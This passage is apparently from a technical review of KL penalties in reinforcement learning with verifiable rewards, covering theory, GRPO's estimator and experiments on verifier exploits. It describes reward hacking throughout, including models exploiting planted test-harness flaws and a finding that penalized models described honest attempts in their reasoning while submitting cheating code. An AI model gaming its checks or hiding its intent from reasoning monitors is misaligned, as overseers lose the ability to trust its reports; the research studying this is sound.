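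A small penalty only slightly favors the filtered policy. The policy that always writes code has a divergence of ln(1/0.10), or 2.30, compared with ln(1/0.28), or 1.27, for the filtered one. At β = 0.04, the difference amounts to 0.04 of a reward point. Training could easily reach the exploit first and then take a long time to move away from it.

Dymetman also points out that a real model may be unable to represent the filtered policy exactly. In a toy example, the verifier accepts three of five possible responses. One candidate policy nearly matches the filtered proportions, and the verifier accepts 93% of its responses. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single accepted response, and the verifier accepts 98% of its responses. The example's probabilities imply that the second policy scores higher on the objective once β falls below about 0.064. Dymetman's concern is lost variety among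 correct answers, but the favored response could just as well be a wrong answer that exploits the verifier. In that case, wrong answers would make up 36% of accepted responses under the first policy and 90% under the second.

### Three worked cases

Suppose first that the model can already solve a problem and the verifier has a minor flaw, with t = 0.30 and f = 0.01. The verifier rejects only wrong responses.

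| β | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30.0% | 1.0% | 69.0% |
| 1 | 53.2% | 1.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.3 | 89.7% | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| 0.1 | 96.8% | 3.2% | 0.01% |

As β shrinks, accuracy rises toward 0.30/0.31, or 96.8%, even though the exploit becomes about three times as common. A stronger penalty therefore only makes the model worse at this problem. More generally, a smaller β raises the accuracy of the ideal policy whenever accepted responses are correct more often than rejected ones.

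Next, suppose that the reference model never solves the problem but has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an exploit. At β = 0.04, the exploit's odds rise from one in a million to about 72,000 to 1 in its favor, so it takes almost all the probability. The exploit's probability stays below half only if e^{1/β} is less than a million, so β must be above 1/ln(1,000,000), or about 0.072.

The third case is a different problem with no exploit and a correct solution that the reference model finds once in 100 million attempts. The probability of that solution would rise to 99.9% at β = 0.04, but only to about 1% at β = 0.072, the value that limits the earlier exploit.

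The table gives the final probability of a behavior that starts out rare, assuming that the verifier accepts nothing else.

| Probability in the reference model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.0724 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 68.8% | 99.0% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.02% | 1.0% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a trillion | Almost 0 | 0.0001% | 6.7% |

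The formula has no term for correctness, so the same row applies to an exploit and to a new line of reasoning. A penalty can separate the two only if exploits are rarer in the reference model than the correct solutions that training needs to find. If the reference model produces an exploit in one of every million responses to a problem and a correct solution in one of every 100 million, 99% of accepted responses are exploits at every β.

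These figures describe where training would settle if it had found the behavior. With the 8,192 responses per step that *DAPO* used, a one-in-a-million exploit would appear about once every 122 steps, and the one-in-100-million solution about once every 12,000. Many runs would end before finding the solution, with or without a penalty.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that if the reference model gives accepted responses zero probability, the best penalized policy is the reference model itself. Giving those responses any probability would make the divergence infinite. Mroueh saw something similar when training a small Qwen model on grade-school math with β at 0.1. The model's average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%, but barely changed on the sampled questions it had never solved at the start.

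### How GRPO's penalty differs

GRPO departs from this ideal in two ways, both of which weaken the penalty.

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. If the verifier accepts a share p of responses, the gap between an accepted response and a rejected one is 1/√(p(1−p)) instead of 1. That gap is never less than 2, so the penalty has at most half its nominal strength. When the verifier accepts 1% or 99% of responses, the gap is about 10 and the penalty has a tenth of its nominal strength. To hold the one-in-a-million exploit at half of responses, β would have to be about 0.145 instead of 0.072.

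Mroueh derives the optimum for each round of GRPO with this scaling. The optimum is still the reference probability times an exponential, and all accepted responses still get the same factor, so f/t doesn't change. Mroueh also proves that any success rate at which GRPO settles is higher than the reference model's. But "success" there means acceptance by the verifier, so the success rate includes exploits that the verifier accepts.

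The other departure comes from how GRPO estimates the divergence. Its per-token estimate is x − ln x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability divided by the current model's. This estimate is correct on average, but training uses its gradient (how the estimate changes as the model changes), which is wrong even on average.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that this gradient belongs to the divergence taken the other way round, from the reference model to the trained one. The intended penalty charges the model for adopting behavior that the reference model rarely produced. The reversed one charges it for abandoning behavior that the reference model often produced. If A(y) is the average advantage of a response, the policy settles at

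$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - A(y)/\beta}$$

instead of at an exponential. This again gives all accepted responses the same factor, so the proportion of correct to wrong survives. What changes is the treatment of rare behavior. Suppose the verifier accepts only a very rare exploit. In large groups, the formula then puts the exploit's final probability at about 1/(1+β²), almost regardless of how rare it was. At β = 0.04 that is 99.8%, and holding the exploit to half would take a β of about 1.

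Vojnovic and Yun likewise conclude that with a KL coefficient of 0.04, then the default in a popular training library, the reward may largely determine the result. Their analysis ignores clipping and treats each response as a single choice, whereas GRPO applies the KL estimate to each token. The exact figures therefore won't carry over to a real training run.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that the researchers who found the bias recommend ½(ln x)² instead. The value of that estimate is biased, but its gradient is correct when the responses come from the current model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a version in verl, a training library, that reports the value of the first estimate and uses the gradient of the second. As a result, two runs with the same β can have quite different penalties, depending on the software and on whether it rescales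 the rewards.

### Random errors under a penalty

When errors are random, no fixed set of wrong responses earns reward. Correct responses earn J more than wrong ones on average, so the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of being correct by e^{J/β}. For a reference model that is right half the time, a β of 0.5 gives these results:

| J | Accuracy of the best penalized policy |
|---|---|
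| 1 | 88.1% |
| 0.7 | 80.2% |
| 0 | 50.0% |
| −0.1 | 45.0% |

Rad and colleagues reach the same pattern by adding a penalty to their equation for the probability w of a wrong answer. Leaving out a positive factor for the variety of solution methods, it becomes

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2 - \beta\,w(1-w)\left(\ln\frac{w}{1-w} - \ln\frac{w_{\text{ref}}}{1-w_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

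The new term pulls w back toward its value in the reference model. This pull, measured in log-odds, grows without limit as w nears 0 or 1, while the push from the reward fades. The two therefore balance at some point in between. Rad and colleagues prove that there is only one such point and that training reaches it from any starting value between 0 and 1.

If J is positive, the balance point is more accurate than the reference model, though never perfect. If J is zero, the two are equally accurate. If J is negative, the balance point is less accurate, but even a tiny penalty keeps its accuracy above zero.

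When a verifier's J is negative, the penalty limits the damage, but not training at all would be better. Rad and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty for stability and not as a substitute for a better verifier. They did not test this part of the theory, since they set β to zero in all their training runs.

Coin-toss rewards also have J = 0. With a KL penalty, the best policy under these rewards is the reference model, so the penalty should limit both any losses from random rewards and the gains that some Qwen models made from them.

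### Exploits that work on many problems

The results so far treat each problem separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every problem, so what it learns on one affects its answers to the others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studies how this changes the spread of an exploit.

They start from their Proposition 1, the fixed ratio derived above, which assumes a verifier with no false negatives. They define the hack fraction as the share of accepted probability that falls on wrong answers, computed for each problem and then averaged over problems. For every β, the best penalized policy has the same hack fraction as the reference model.

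The average has to be taken problem by problem, because pooling all the accepted responses can mislead. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of a model's responses to an easy problem and 1% of its responses to a hard one, and that exploits make up 2% of the accepted responses to the easy problem and half of those to the hard one. Exploits then make up 2.9% of all accepted responses. If training raises acceptance to 100% on both problems without changing the share of exploits on either, the pooled figure rises to 26%. A developer could mistake this for a model learning to cheat, but the figure rises only because a larger share of the accepted responses now comes from the hard problem.

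Li and colleagues used the 64 multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. The model was a tiny transformer with about 100,000 parameters that answered with one of 100 two-digit strings, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong string per problem. In some runs each problem had its own wrong string, and in others groups of problems shared one, up to all 64 sharing the same one. The verifier's false-positive rate was the same in every run.

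Before reinforcement learning, the model had an accuracy of 0.441 and a hack fraction of 0.128. The table shows the averages over ten runs after 400 steps without a KL penalty.

| Wrong string accepted on | Hack fraction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One problem | 0.025 | 0.974 |
| All 64 problems | 0.160 | 0.840 |

When each exploit worked on only one problem, training nearly eliminated it. The penalized optimum would have kept it at 0.128.

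This is because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Suppose the wrong string is 77. Training makes 77 more likely on a problem where the verifier accepts it, since it earns more than the average reward, and less likely on a problem where the verifier rejects it. Through the shared parameters, the rejection also lowers the probability of 77 on other problems.

In the simplest version, let u be the share of problems that accept the string and V the verifier's overall acceptance rate. Accepting problems push up with a strength of 1 − V and rejecting ones push down with a strength of V, so the net push is

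$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

A string spreads if the share of problems on which the verifier accepts it exceeds the model's current acceptance rate, which started at about 47.5% here. A string accepted on 60% of problems would spread at first, then decline once the model's acceptance rate passed 60%. The verifier's false-positive rate doesn't appear in the formula.

The full version weights each problem by how likely the model is to produce the string on that problem and by how strongly the problems affect each other. It predicted the direction of the exact cross-problem effect for 93% of the averages that Li and colleagues checked, but for only 70% of individual problems. The effects it leaves out were about as large as the one it describes.

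A control experiment gives stronger evidence that sharing one model across problems is responsible. When each problem had its own copy of the model, it no longer mattered how many problems the same string worked on. With a string that worked on every problem, the separate copies reached an accuracy of 0.959.

The results depended heavily on the size of the training steps. At the setting in the table, the ten runs with a universal string ended with hack fractions from 0.02 to 0.56, and five finished below the starting level. With steps three times as large, the hack fraction rose in all ten, by 0.6 on average. It rose by a similar amount under GRPO with groups of eight. With much larger steps, training spread even the single-problem exploits. In every setting where training converged, widely shared exploits did better than narrow ones.

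Two repairs that remove the same number of verifier errors can have different effects on accuracy. Li and colleagues also trained a model whose verifier had both kinds of flaw, one universal string and a separate string for each problem. Removing either kind eliminated 64 errors, but accuracy reached 0.987 after they removed the universal string and only 0.909 after they removed the separate ones. With larger steps, the gap grew to 38 points. The reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so the difference would not have been visible in the training record.

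Li and colleagues suggest that this could reconcile earlier findings. The bugs that Zhang's weak test suites missed mostly worked on one problem each and did not spread, whereas altering the test file in Khalifa and colleagues' number game worked on every problem and sometimes became dominant. The idea is plausible but untested, since nobody has measured how widely the exploits in those experiments were shared across problems. It also implies that Zhang's false positives should have declined, but they stayed level. The arithmetic model is far smaller than any language model, and it learned its wrong strings from planted examples instead of discovering them.

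### What a strong penalty cost

Li and colleagues then added a KL penalty, which they calculated exactly instead of using GRPO's estimate. When each exploit worked on only one problem, raising β to 0.3 brought the hack fraction back to its starting level, as Proposition 1 predicts, but accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821.

By the formula for the best policy, if 12.8% of accepted responses are exploits, accuracy cannot exceed 87.2%, however small β is. So the penalty lost roughly 11 of the 16 points by restoring exploits that unpenalized training had removed. The other five or so came from rejected answers. At β = 0.3, the odds of accepted answers rise by a factor of only 28, which is too little on problems the model could hardly solve to begin with.

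The same pull toward the starting proportions would help if training were spreading the exploit. With a universal string and plain gradient descent, a simpler training method, accuracy fell to zero without a penalty. The best penalized policy at β = 0.3 would still be roughly 80% accurate, because the starting proportions were almost the same as with the narrow exploits. The value of a penalty therefore depends on whether training would otherwise improve or worsen the mix of accepted responses, which a developer can't tell from the reward.

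### Why short exploits are cheap

A KL penalty can also be much smaller for a change confined to a few tokens than for a change spread over a long solution. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the divergence adds up token by token.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state this as a lemma for training without an answer key in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. They reward responses whose final answer matches the most common one in the group. A model can earn this reward by reasoning better, or by giving the same answer to everything. The second route incurs only a small KL penalty, because the reward depends only on the final answer and changing that answer affects only a few tokens. The lemma is about the relative size of the penalty and gives no threshold for β.

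Suppose the reference model gives a stock answer one time in 1,000 and the trained model always gives it. The divergence is then ln(1,000), or about 6.9. If the trained model instead improves its reasoning over 500 tokens, with an average divergence of 0.05 per token, the total is 25. The KL penalty is therefore more than three times as large for the better reasoning as for the stock answer, even though each token changes only slightly.

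In Ye and colleagues' experiments, models trained on majority votes often improved early and then got sharply worse, eventually giving the same final answer to whole batches of different questions. The listed settings include a KL penalty with β = 0.005. At that strength, the penalty would reduce the reward for the stock answer above by 0.035 points, so it could hardly have prevented the collapse.

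The lemma concerns majority votes, but many exploits that fool other verifiers are also short. They include the single symbols and stock opening phrases that language-model judges accepted, and the keyword "python" in the arithmetic task. A short trigger can still incur a large KL penalty if the reference model almost never produces it, or if it changes everything that follows, as "python" did. But when a trigger is both short and fairly common in the reference model's output, a penalty strong enough to block it would also block most long changes in reasoning.

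Ye and colleagues excluded the answer tokens from the update rather than strengthening the penalty. The model could then earn more reward only by changing its reasoning. They also changed how the votes counted. With both changes, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% on nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for the best checkpoint from ordinary majority voting and 43.9% for training with the correct answers. Excluding tokens requires knowing in advance which ones the model would use to exploit the reward. That is easy for a boxed answer, but not for a program or for a phrase that could appear anywhere in the response.

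## What happened when models were trained with and without a KL penalty?

In the most direct comparison, a KL penalty lowered accuracy or barely changed it when a rule checked the answers, but raised accuracy when a small language model judged them. In coding environments where models could cheat, penalties delayed cheating but usually did not prevent it. There seems to be no clean test of the argument for dropping the penalty. Much of the evidence also comes from Qwen models, which can improve for reasons unrelated to the reward.

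### The same models with two verifiers

Ackermann and colleagues came closest to testing the argument, because they varied both the verifier and the regularizer (any term that restrains what a model learns, such as a KL penalty). They trained two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. In some runs, a rule compared the final answer with the answer key. In others, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored the response from 1 to 5, given the problem and the correct answer.

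They trained models with each verifier using no regularizer, a KL penalty (β = 0.05), or gradient regularization, an existing technique they adapted to this kind of training. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Regularizer | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
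| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based checker, the KL penalty lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger one. With the judge, it raised accuracy by 3.5 points for the smaller model and 53.6 for the larger one. The 3.5-point gain could be chance, since accuracy varied by about that much between repeated runs. The 53.6-point gain compares single runs but is too large to dismiss. Without a regularizer, the larger model ended up far worse than before training, and the smaller one learned to exploit the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and new HTML tags.

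Using a better verifier helped more than adding a KL penalty. The larger model reached 72.9% with the rule-based checker and no KL penalty, but only 55.5% with the judge and a KL penalty.

The results with learned reward models were more like those with the judge. Ackermann and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, this time tuning the strength of each regularizer. They then measured how often GPT-4.1 nano preferred the models' responses to reference responses. The KL penalty raised this win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

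So the penalty helped when the reward came from a neural network but not when it came from a rule. This is the best experimental support for Liu and colleagues' reason for dropping the penalty. But the math comparison was somewhat unfair to the penalty, because Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β there. They tried two learning rates for gradient regularization and for training without a regularizer, and chose the higher one for gradient regularization.

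The rule-based reward also scored formatting. A correct answer earned 2 points and correct formatting earned up to 3, so a well-formatted wrong answer could get more than half of the maximum. Without a regularizer, the smaller model optimized formatting at the expense of accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues consider this a kind of reward hacking, even though neither part of the reward was easy to exploit by itself.

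The smaller model's starting score of 3.0% suggests it had trouble with the required format. If so, much of its gain came from learning how to present answers, and the penalty may have lowered accuracy mainly by slowing that learning. The penalty was too weak to stop the model from eventually learning this. With 2 points for a correct answer and β at 0.05, the optimal policy under the penalty would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e⁴⁰.

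### How gradient regularization works

Gradient regularization limits how sharply the reward changes around the model's current behavior, rather than how far the model has moved from the reference model. If two solutions differ only by a few extra brackets, their true rewards should be about the same, so if a judge scores one much higher, at least one score is wrong. A model that relies on such an error sits on a narrow peak, where a small change to its weights would lose much of the reward. Gradient regularization steers training toward broader peaks.

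The gradient of the training loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Its overall size, or norm, measures how steep the loss is. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Sample and score a batch of responses, and compute the gradient g at the current weights φ.
2. Move the weights a short distance in the direction that makes the loss worse, to φ + εg.
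3. Compute the gradient again there, using the same responses. Call it g′.
4. Return to the original weights and update them using both gradients:

$$g + \gamma\,\frac{g' - g}{\varepsilon}$$

The fraction approximates the direction in which the loss gets steeper most quickly. The update reduces the loss while moving away from that direction, and γ controls how strongly it moves away.

In the math experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the formula reduces to g′. Each update is then the step that would improve a slightly worse version of the model. This is close to sharpness-aware minimization, an older method for training neural networks that generalize well.

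Computing the extra gradient adds little to the total training time. In runs on the MATH dataset, it raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. Gradient regularization can also make up for a weaker judge. The smaller model did about as well on GSM8K with regularization and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge as it did with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no regularization.

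The theory behind the method is weaker than the results. The proof assumes that similar responses should get similar rewards, but in math, answers of 36 and 37 differ by one character and only one can be right. The proof also treats responses as points in a continuous space, whereas text consists of discrete tokens.

A more practical limit is that an exploit can sit on a broad peak in the reward instead of a narrow one. Once a model always writes the keyword "python" in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task, every response earns the same reward, so the gradient nearly vanishes and gradient regularization has almost nothing to penalize. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even encourage reward hacking on a broad but wrong peak. They did not see this happen, and in their judge experiments the gradient norm rose as hacking began. But they did not test a planted flaw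 like the keyword rule.

### Getting worse with a rule-based checker

Ackermann and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH with a rule-based reward. After 1,000 steps, accuracy had risen from 46.3% to 54.8% without a regularizer and to 57.6% with gradient regularization. They grouped the test problems by how often the untrained model solved problems of the same topic and difficulty level.

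| Accuracy of the untrained model | Before training | No regularizer, step 250 | No regularizer, step 1,000 | Gradient regularization, step 250 | Gradient regularization, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 11.7% | 15.2% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| 20–40% | 31.9% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 39.8% | 41.8% |
| 40–60% | 49.1% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| 60–80% | 68.0% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 75.7% | 76.5% |
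| Over 80% | 83.0% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 89.2% |

Without a regularizer, accuracy fell after step 250 in every group except the easiest. With gradient regularization, it rose in all five.

Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the unregularized model hacked the reward by concentrating on easy questions. The results support this only loosely. The largest fall, 2.3 points, was in the second-easiest group, and the hardest group lost 0.9. Solving easy questions correctly also doesn't exploit the verifier. The model may have become too specialized to its training problems. Or it may have optimized for a bonus of up to 1 point, included in the reward to encourage reasoning, for features such as numbered lists and the word "Step".

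Whatever the cause, a model can lose accuracy on new problems even when a reliable rule checks its answers, so regularization can still be useful. The experiment had no run with a KL penalty, so it doesn't show whether one would have helped.

### Resetting the reference model

Developers can also keep the KL penalty but change the reference model it measures distance from. *ProRL* (2025), a recipe for unusually long training with verifiable rewards, replaced the reference model with the current model when the reward stopped improving. According to Ackermann and colleagues, these reference resets were meant to stop the penalty from outweighing the reward late in training.

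In theory, each reset loosens the penalty. If training reaches the best penalized policy π₁ and then starts again with π₁ as the reference model, the next optimum is

$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for the original reference model with β cut in half. After i rounds of training, the penalty is equivalent to one with strength β/i.

Resets therefore weaken the protection against rare exploits. Suppose the original model produces an exploit once in a million responses, and the verifier accepts nothing else. With β at 0.1, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward uses the exploit in 2.2% of responses. After one reset and another full round of training, that share rises to 99.8%.

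Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on summarizing Reddit posts. A large reward model judged the summaries in place of human readers, and a smaller one, trained on its preferences, supplied the reward. With resets, the large model rated 78.1% of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's summaries above the reference summaries, compared with 62.2% without resets. Resets raised this share by 7.9 and 16.1 points for two other models and lowered it by half a point for a fourth.

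For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, neither a smaller constant β nor one that decreased in stages did as well as resets, which suggests that resets do more than loosen the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to continuing to train after the reward had leveled off. During that time, the gradient norm fell and the small reward model became more accurate on the summaries the policy was generating.

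On AlpacaFarm, however, resets did slightly worse than an ordinary KL penalty for two of the three models. All of these comparisons used learned reward models, so they don't show how well resets work with a math checker or a test suite.

### Different strengths of penalty

A KL penalty may be harmless at one strength and harmful at another, so testing a single value of β can be misleading. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared GRPO without the penalty to GRPO with β at 0.001 and at 0.1. The model was about as accurate with β at 0.001 as without the penalty, but more than 5 percentage points less accurate with β at 0.1.

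The most informative experiment on cheating in coding tests comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used open models to repeat Anthropic's experiments on reward hacking. They trained two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, on competition programming problems.

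The test harness had three planted flaws. A program could end the test process early and report success, return an object that counted as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that turned failures into passes. The prompt described these tricks but included an instruction not to use them.

Golechha and colleagues trained four models with KL penalty coefficients (β) of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. Each model learned to cheat with most of these values. For the larger Olmo model, they also tried 0.1 and several ways of describing the tricks. Cheating appeared sooner and more consistently when β was lower. However, most settings had only one run, and in one run the larger Olmo model learned to cheat and then stopped.

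This was a hard test for a KL penalty. The reference model saw the same prompt, including its description of the tricks, which probably made it more likely to produce them and so reduced the penalty for using them. The experimenters had also removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try, so the model could earn little reward without cheating. A penalty might work better against a trick that the model has to discover for itself, but only if the penalty is strong enough.

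The penalty may also have made cheating harder to detect. In two runs with the smaller Olmo model, cheating was about equally common with β at 0 and at 0.02. But at 0.02, the model much more often described an honest attempt in its reasoning and then submitted code that cheated. Golechha and colleagues saw a similar difference with the larger Olmo model, but they do not claim that the penalty caused it, because they ran so few comparisons.

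A KL penalty could plausibly lead a model to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. The reasoning usually takes up far more tokens than the code that cheats, so most of the penalty for openly planning to cheat would fall on the reasoning. A model can reduce the penalty by keeping its reasoning close to what the reference model would have written and changing only that short piece of code. This would be a serious drawback for developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch reward hacking.

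Hu and colleagues also ran coding experiments with and without a KL penalty, but the runs differed in other ways, so they don't isolate the penalty's effect. When the prompt described the tricks, the runs had no penalty and sampled 16 responses per problem. When the models had learned about the test environment from documents, the runs used a penalty with a β of 0.01, sampled 32 responses per problem and started from different versions of the models. Cheating emerged in both sets of runs, so a weak penalty does not reliably prevent it.

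Results with language-model judges conflict. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge on tasks without a checkable answer, using a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard for true quality. The policies hacked the judge to a similar extent at every β from 0 to 0.1, but in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments a β of 0.05 rescued the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

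The kind of exploit may explain the difference. Strange brackets and new HTML tags are improbable under the reference model, so they incur a large KL penalty. On open-ended tasks, a model can probably get a high score from a judge with fluent text that differs much less from its usual writing. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so this is a guess.

A KL penalty can also help somewhat when there is no external verifier. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for being confident in their own answers, a method that often ends in collapse. A penalty with β = 0.005 moderately reduced the collapse of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

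### Why none of this is a clean test

A clean test would train the same model with an accurate verifier and with a flawed one, try several values of β with each, and measure the true reward over repeated runs. Ackermann and colleagues varied the verifier but used only one β for math. Golechha and colleagues varied β, but they trained with the flaws removed only at β = 0.02, so their results can't show how the effect of β depends on the verifier. Li and colleagues controlled both the flaws and the penalty much better, but only in their tiny multiplication model.

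The choice of models also weakens the evidence. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model. Because some Qwen models improve a lot even with random rewards, a high score after training without a penalty is weak evidence that the verifier was accurate or that omitting the penalty was wise.

In theory, the penalty also reduces any gain unrelated to the reward. That gain could therefore differ between runs of the same Qwen model with and without a penalty, so comparing them may not avoid the problem.

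In Shao and colleagues' experiments, correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 29.1 points, and random rewards, assigned by coin toss, raised it by 21.4. Suppose a KL penalty cut both gains by 10 points. Correct rewards would still have a 7.7-point advantage, so the penalty would have removed only improvement that didn't depend on the verifier. A developer who looked only at the run with correct rewards might wrongly conclude that the penalty had blocked a third of what the model could learn from the verifier.

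This doesn't undermine every result. Chance can't explain why the same Qwen model finished at 1.9% without a penalty and 55.5% with one. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models that Ackermann and colleagues used also respond less reliably to random rewards than the specialized math model does. The problem is more serious for small differences, such as the 2.8 points between the two MATH runs.

Several controls would make such comparisons more convincing:

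- A run with random rewards at each value of β would show how much of a gain, or of a penalty's cost, has nothing to do with correctness.
- Problems written after the model's training data was collected would rule out remembered answers.
- Models from other families would show whether the result depends on Qwen's particular habits. The coding experiments with Olmo and GPT-OSS and the judge experiment with Llama already help here, and in both of them penalties did little to prevent hacking.

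Gupta and Joshi recommend all of these for research on verifier errors generally, plus a baseline that rewards only formatting and a record of the true reward alongside the training reward. Comparisons of KL penalties should also state how the software estimates the KL divergence and whether it rescales rewards.

### Other reasons for a penalty

Some reasons for keeping a KL penalty, such as preserving variety in a model's answers, would apply even if the verifier never made a mistake. Dymetman cites several studies in which RLVR raised pass@1 but reduced the share of problems the model could solve given many attempts, sometimes below that of the model before RLVR.

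Li and colleagues' equations show how this can happen. Consider one prompt with its own parameters and two responses that the verifier always accepts, with probabilities π₁ and π₂. If V is the share of all responses that it accepts, simple gradient training without a penalty changes the ratio between them at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - V)$$

The probability gap between the more common response and less common ones grows until the model's responses are almost always accepted. If two correct methods start at 30% and 10%, training favors the first even though both earn the same reward. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion that, without a penalty, the model ends up using only the valid strategies that were most probable at the start. A KL penalty counteracts this by favoring the reference model's proportions.

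Another reason to keep the KL penalty is to make training more stable, though the evidence that it does is mixed. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese open model, kept it for this reason. The Olmo 3 developers reported no instability after removing it.

The case for using a penalty to preserve other abilities is weaker. Cai and colleagues' Llama model lost much of its general knowledge when trained on math with noisy rewards, even with β at 0.001. In the *Tandem* experiments, where the frozen reference model had to work with the trained model's reasoning, a β of 0.001 did not make that reasoning easier for it to follow. A β of 0.1 kept the wording closest to the reference model's own, but accuracy fell both when the trained model worked alone and when the two worked together.

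Average scores can hide lost abilities. Gupta and Joshi describe models trained without answer keys that could no longer solve 21.6% of problems and had newly learned to solve only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed level or rose. A more direct way to preserve abilities is to keep training them. OpenAI did this in 2022 when training models to follow instructions, by mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning.
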